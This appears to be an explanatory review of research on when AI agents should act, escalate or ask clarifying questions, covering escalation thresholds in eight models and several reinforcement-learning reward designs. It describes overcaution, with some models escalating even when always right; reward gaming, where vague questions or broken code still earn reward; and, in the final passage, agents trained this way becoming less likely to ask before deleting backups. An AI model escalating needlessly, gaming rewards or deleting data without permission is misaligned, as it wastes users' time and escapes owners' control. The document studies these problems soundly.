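A low miss rate doesn't guarantee better answers, because support can mislead. In diagnosis, extra evidence corrected 10.6% of Qwen's answers, yet overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so the evidence must have turned about 11% of answers from right to wrong. The miss rate doesn't count these new errors. For diagnosis, mathematics and the table questions, the experiments also used the known right answers to judge whether support had helped. A company would usually have to rely on a rougher sign, such as whether the answer changed.

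### The thresholds of eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how language models make this choice without special training. They tested eight models on four kinds of decision with recorded human outcomes: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Most conditions used 250 cases.

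In the first turn of each case, the model made a prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. To separate caution from confidence, the researchers told the model how reliable a prediction was likely to be. In a loan case, they might tell it that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but the models started from very different escalation rates. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column converts this threshold into costs using the threshold rule.

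| Model | Implicit threshold | How many times worse than a question an error would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right, which no costs would justify. The other thresholds aren't wrong in themselves, since the instructions in this test didn't mention costs. But a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts alone far more often, and it couldn't have predicted the change from the models' size or family. The figures are approximate because some models' escalation rates didn't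 fall steadily.

The researchers next removed the stated accuracy. They inferred each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy by finding the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments, so no single correction would fix both errors. The method assumes that a model without a stated accuracy behaves as if it had been given a particular one, which may not be true.

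Confidence and caution were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was the most overconfident model on average but also one of the two most cautious. In a fifth set of cases, on which people a self-driving car should save, six models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the stated accuracy made little difference.

### Stating the costs and teaching the rule

If a model's confidence threshold for acting is wrong for a company, the easiest fix is to tell the model how bad errors are. Researchers told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. They counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

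| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen barely used the costs unless it could reason before choosing. When it reasoned without the costs, its predictions improved but it escalated less, so the reasoning didn't help. GPT-5-mini gained separately from seeing the costs and from reasoning more, perhaps because users can't turn its reasoning off completely. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition.

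Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate templated worked answers. Each answer subtracted the stated accuracy from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied this by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. At a stated accuracy of 91% and a ratio of 4, for example, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, which is below 1, so the model should act. The training covered hotel bookings, loans and comments, with ratios from 2 to 50.

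The trained model then chose correctly in every test case for 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and wording, including all those with the film cases it had never seen. It scored 98.3% on the other combination. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju attribute the shortfall to a case in which acting and escalating had equal costs.

This result shows less about judgment than it seems to. The instructions stated the model's accuracy, and the training taught it how to use that number. The film cases also stated an accuracy, so they tested whether the model could do the same arithmetic on a new subject, not whether it could tell how likely it was to be right.

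Removing the stated accuracy lowered the score to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates performance, because many of the choices were easy. An agent that assumed an accuracy of 80% in every case would act at cost ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at 8 or more. Those choices would all be right whenever the true accuracy was between 75% and 87.5%. At a ratio of 4, where the made-up accuracy figure mattered most, the trained model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

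Training on worked answers taught the model to apply a threshold, which is useful when the model can get its accuracy from another source. For example, a company could record how often managers correct each kind of guess and give the agent that rate. But when the agent prepares its first sales report, no one has recorded how often it guesses the time zone correctly, so it has to estimate its own chance of being right.

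## Training agents to ask selectively

An agent that can apply a threshold still has to detect when it lacks information. Reinforcement learning can train this indirectly by rewarding questions about real gaps more than other questions. To tell the two apart, the grader needs a record of exactly what is missing, so researchers usually start from a complete task and remove some details.

### A reward for hitting gaps

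Elfeki and colleagues used HiL-Bench tasks for training as well as testing. Ask-F1, their measure of question quality, gives one score to a whole attempt, so it doesn't indicate which questions helped. They replaced it with a two-part reward. The agent gains 0.3 for each question that targets an unresolved gap and loses 0.1 for each question that targets no gap or asks about one already resolved. At the end of the attempt, it also gains a reward equal to the share of the task's gaps that it found.

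Let q be the chance that a question hits a gap. If only the reward per question counted, asking would pay on average when

0.3 × q − 0.1 × (1 − q) > 0,

which means q > 25%. In a task with four gaps, each hit also adds a quarter to the final reward, so a hit is worth 0.55 and the condition becomes

0.55 × q − 0.1 × (1 − q) > 0,

or q > 15.4%. An agent does best to keep asking even if five out of six questions miss.

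This reward puts more weight on finding every gap than Ask-F1 does. Suppose one agent finds all four gaps but also asks ten questions that find none, while another finds two gaps with two questions. The first earns 1.2 + 1 − 1 = 1.2 and the second earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, although their Ask-F1 scores are 44% and 67%. If an unresolved gap costs 10 and a question costs 1, as in the sales report example, the first agent's total cost is 14 and the second's is 22. That company is therefore better off with the first agent, which the training reward ranks higher and Ask-F1 ranks lower.

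This scheme doesn't reward solving the task, so an agent that asks four good questions and then writes broken code still gets the full reward of 2.2. This does limited harm on HiL-Bench, because an agent can't solve a task there without resolving every gap.

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, with separate runs for database and coding tasks. In both runs, the model asked fewer questions that didn't address a gap, resolved more gaps and solved more tasks. These runs produced the 28- and 17-point gains in Ask-F1 that Scale AI reported. In each run, the model also improved on the type of task it hadn't been trained on, though by less.

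Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. A simpler habit, asking several narrow questions, could explain part of the transfer. It would help in both kinds of task because the same simulated colleague answers in both, rejecting broad questions and resolving one gap at a time. Every test task also contained gaps, so the experiment can't show whether the trained model would refrain from asking when a task has none.

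### Scoring a question by what the reply adds

A list of gaps takes a lot of work to write. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, propose a reward called CIGAsk that needs only the right answer to each task and a label saying whether the request is ambiguous. It scores a question by how much the user's reply helps a model predict the right answer:

information gain = log P(right answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer, given the same conversation without the reply).

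The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change. Suppose the agent asks about the time zone, and the reply raises the frozen model's probability for the correct sales total from 30% to 60%. The gain is log 2, or about 0.69. Training multiplies it by 0.3, so the agent receives a reward of about 0.21 for the question. If the agent asks "Can you give me more context?" and the manager only repeats the request, the probability stays about the same and the agent receives almost no reward.

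Information gain can only reward questions that the model asks, so Li and colleagues add a second term for the decision to ask:

| | Request is ambiguous | Request is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model doesn't ask | −0.3 | 0 |

If q is the chance that the request is ambiguous, this term favors asking when

0.3 × q − 0.3 × (1 − q) > −0.3 × q,

or q > 1/3. PACT's reward has the same break-even point when questions are free. A better final answer also earns more in CIGAsk, which lowers the threshold. If asking raises the answer's score by 0.5 on ambiguous requests, for example, the model should ask when q is above 21%, even before counting the information gain.

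The label means only that a request has more than one reading. A request for the sales report could still be labeled "ambiguous" if all the stores close early and both time zones give the same totals. The model would then lose 0.3 for sensibly not asking.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using a simulated user, GPT-4o, that was given the intended meaning of each request. Their main test has 1,952 questions about financial tables. In one, the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The table below shows what each part of the reward contributed for the larger model. The answer score, out of 100, measures word overlap with the right answer.

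| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gain | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and when to ask | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The term for when to ask accounts for most of the rise in questions. The information gain term seems to improve the quality of the questions. On requests where the model asked something, adding this term to the other two raised the answer score from 70.0 to 76.8.

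The fully trained model still asked too often. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests it would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, which means about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. After the same training, Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, asked far fewer needless questions. It asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. The reward can therefore train a model to ask few needless questions, but it doesn't do so reliably.

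All of these figures come from single training runs. Raising the size of the when-to-ask term from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the answer score from 79.5 to 70.3, a larger drop than removing information gain caused. Differences this large between runs make the exact contribution of each term uncertain.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reward to customer service agents that use tools. A separate 1.7-billion-parameter model monitors the agent and decides after each tool call whether to ask the customer a question. Its reward is the rise in the likelihood of the customer's true goal. Not asking gives a reward of zero, and a pointless exchange tends to lower the likelihood slightly, so the reward discourages needless questions without any labels for ambiguity.

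Training cut the number of questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Averaged over five agents, the share of tasks completed rose from 23.6% with no questions to 27.3%. One of the two test sets has only 50 tasks, so each task changes the score on it by two percentage points.

The two studies disagree about whether to score information gain with a frozen copy of the model. When Li and colleagues used the model in training instead, the answer score fell to 60.7 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. Deng and colleagues scored with the model in training from the start, and the model's reward rose steadily.

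A judge model could instead rate each question directly. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for using the right format and for asking questions that a judge found relevant, clear and specific. They gave no reward for completing the task, yet success in booking conversations rose from 26% to 46%. However, they built the training conversations from the same collection they used for testing, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest that this overlap matters. Deng and colleagues' judge-trained model did as well as their information-gain model on online shopping, the domain it was trained on, but completed 8.0% of airline tasks, compared with 17.3% for the information-gain model.

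### Questions that matter and that users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, first measured which missing details in real software bug reports most hurt a coding agent's success. They removed different kinds of information from 500 reports and had the agent attempt 700 of the shortened versions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports. The loss of error messages and other descriptions of the failure was most strongly associated with lower success, followed by the loss of details about how to make the fix. The margins of error overlapped, so this ranking is tentative.

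A question about an important detail is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. People who report a bug can usually share an error message or their version number, but few can describe the order in which the program's internal components run.

Their reward gives equal weight to four scores:

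- the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer;
- the share that are specific to this report and don't duplicate one another;
- the share that the user can answer;
- the average importance of the information requested.

A set of questions that fails an early check gets no reward and isn't scored on the later checks. Without this order, a model could raise its answerability score by asking for information already in the report.

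Each score is an average over the questions, so a fourth question raises the reward only if it scores higher than the average of the first three. HiL-Bench's reward adds up successful questions, and it makes a question with a one-in-six chance of success worth asking. The two designs would therefore train quite different habits, even with the same simulated user.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask all its questions before a separate coding agent began work. Running the coding agent for every set of questions would have made training too expensive, so the reward doesn't include task success. They then tested the model on 250 reports:

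| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| Imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Training without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Training without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Training with all four scores | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

The small trained model asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5, and the number of tasks they solved differed by only three. Both recovered roughly 70% to 75% of the performance lost to missing information. The small model asked about the failure itself in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5, which probably explains why it needed fewer.

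Only 37% of its questions were answerable, about the same share as GPT-5's, so it got about one useful answer per report on average. The large effect of the answerability score is also hard to explain. Removing it lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%, but lowered the share of tasks solved by 12 points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's context. However, 34% of GPT-5 nano's questions were also answerable, and it asked twice as many, yet the agent still solved 29.6% of the tasks with its help. Some of the drop may be due to chance differences between training runs.

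This design also leaves out gaps that appear only once work begins. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved few gaps when it had to ask before exploring. A model that asks all its questions at the start would face the same problem.

### Better questions, but too few

In these experiments, training improved the models' questions more clearly than their judgment about when to stop. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, examined the two separately. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and had Qwen3-8B question a simulated user and then write a full description. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the final description.

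One version of the model trained with a user who answered every question, and another with a user who could stop answering at any point. In both cases, the software set the number of questions equal to the number of hidden details, so the model learned what to ask but never had to choose when to stop asking.

With a patient user and that same number of questions, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details, compared with 78.2% for the model trained with patient users and 76.4% for the one trained with impatient users. When the models could not ask questions, all three recovered between 14% and 18%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

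The researchers then let the models decide when to stop asking, allowing up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. With a patient user, the patient-trained model asked 1.9 fewer questions than before and the impatient-trained model asked 4.8 fewer. Recovery fell by an average of 7 to 13 percentage points across settings. Questions carried no penalty in this test, so every useful question the models skipped was a loss, although a real user might have welcomed somewhat fewer questions.

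Training with impatient users didn't improve results with such users either. When the number of questions matched the number of hidden details, the model trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% with them, while the model trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. Training with users who might leave was meant to teach the model to ask the most valuable questions first, but the reward counted every detail equally, so the order of the questions made little difference to the reward.

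The better questions carried over to people. In a study, 76 participants each looked at a picture, described it, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Its questions improved the final image's similarity to the target almost twice as much, although both improvements were small. People also read and wrote more text in total because the trained assistant's questions were longer. The assistant asked something at every turn until the person stopped, so the study didn't test how well it decides when to stop.

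### One question short

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) let models learn when to stop asking questions. A shopper asks something like "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets are in view, and the model sees a list of the objects the shopper might mean. At each turn, the model can either ask about one attribute, such as brand, price or position, or name an object and end the conversation. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1, with at most three questions allowed.

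With these rewards, guessing between two remaining jackets earns 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them leads to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A model that guesses instead of asking that last question has failed to learn which choice earns more reward.

All the methods began with the same 7-billion-parameter model. For imitation, the researchers wrote a program that knew the right object and always asked about the attribute that best divided the remaining candidates. The model learned to copy its choices. The other methods started from this imitation model and continued with reinforcement learning:

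- GRPO compares four attempts at the same conversation and gives every step of an attempt the same credit.
- ArCHer trains a second part of the model to estimate, at each turn, whether asking or answering will earn more.
- BACE, the researchers' own method, leaves the imitation model unchanged and trains only a small chooser, which also receives a list of the candidates still possible.

The table shows how often each method answered after the right number of questions, averaged over five training runs for the reinforcement learning methods.

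| Questions needed | Imitation | GRPO | ArCHer | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (550 cases) | 98% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Two (184 cases) | 89% | 70% | 65% | 85% |
| Three or more (48 cases) | 67% | 35% | 34% | 83% |

ArCHer fell behind in all five runs, usually because it answered when it still needed to ask one more question. GRPO's average on cases that need two questions is low mainly because of one run, in which the model stopped asking a second question partway through training. Its overall reward was still 0.926, close to the 0.938 for imitation, because cases that need several questions are rare.

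That rarity probably explains much of the failure. Two thirds of the training conversations needed no question and only 162 of 11,082 needed exactly three, so the model was seldom rewarded for continuing to ask. Imitation training had an advantage because it used 18,600 extra conversations that needed one to three questions. Without them, it earned only 0.908. The result is therefore weak evidence that imitation is better in general, but it does show that reinforcement learning can damage a model's existing habit of asking, even when the reward favors that habit.

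Imitation also depends on a program that can pick the right next question. Someone could write one for a list of jackets with recorded attributes, but nobody has one for the sales report. BACE needs only the outcome, and it reached 0.940. However, more than 99% of its decisions followed a rule the researchers could have written by hand, which was to ask while more than one candidate remained. A clear request also came with a list of only one object, so the agent could tell from the list's length whether to ask.

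### What carries over to real use

The users in these experiments, simulated or human, are unusually good at answering. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's simulated user always gives the exact attribute, and the people in the image study could look at the picture while they answered. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' simulated user is more realistic because it can't answer anything that the original report left out.

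A simulated user can also be too helpful. Deng and colleagues found they needed a strict one that reveals information only in reply to a specific, relevant question. With a less strict user, a model could ask something vague, receive the whole goal and get a high reward.

Unreliable replies during training cause the opposite problem, making a model ask too little. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the trained model's answer score fell from 79.5 to 67.7, and the share of ambiguous requests on which it asked a question fell from 87% to 46%. In a check of eight cases, only one of the small simulator's replies matched the intended meaning. When asked which period it meant, for example, it might name the wrong year. This suggests that the model learned to ask less because questions earn little reward when the replies are wrong. Training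 on conversations with real users who are often mistaken or vague could have the same effect.

The gaps in the requests are also artificial. Each reward depends on knowing the answer, the user's goal or the missing details in advance. Researchers have this information when they removed the details themselves, but nobody has it for most real requests. People also tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues' random deletions may not follow that pattern.

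The trained models had between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest leading models already do much better on HiL-Bench than the ones that Elfeki and colleagues first tested. These experiments can't show whether the same rewards would help larger models less, or help them more because such models ask useful questions more often from the start.

None of these rewards covers approval requests. Suppose the sales agent asks whether it may delete last year's backups, and the owner agrees. The reply doesn't make the correct sales total any more likely, so the information gain is zero. Under HiL-Bench's rules, the request would match no gap and lose 0.1. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' grader would mark it unanswerable unless the original report mentioned the permission. An agent trained only on such rewards could become better at asking about time zones and slightly less likely to ask before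 deleting files. To avoid this, a developer would need training tasks in which acting without permission loses reward, and others in which the agent already has permission and should proceed without asking.
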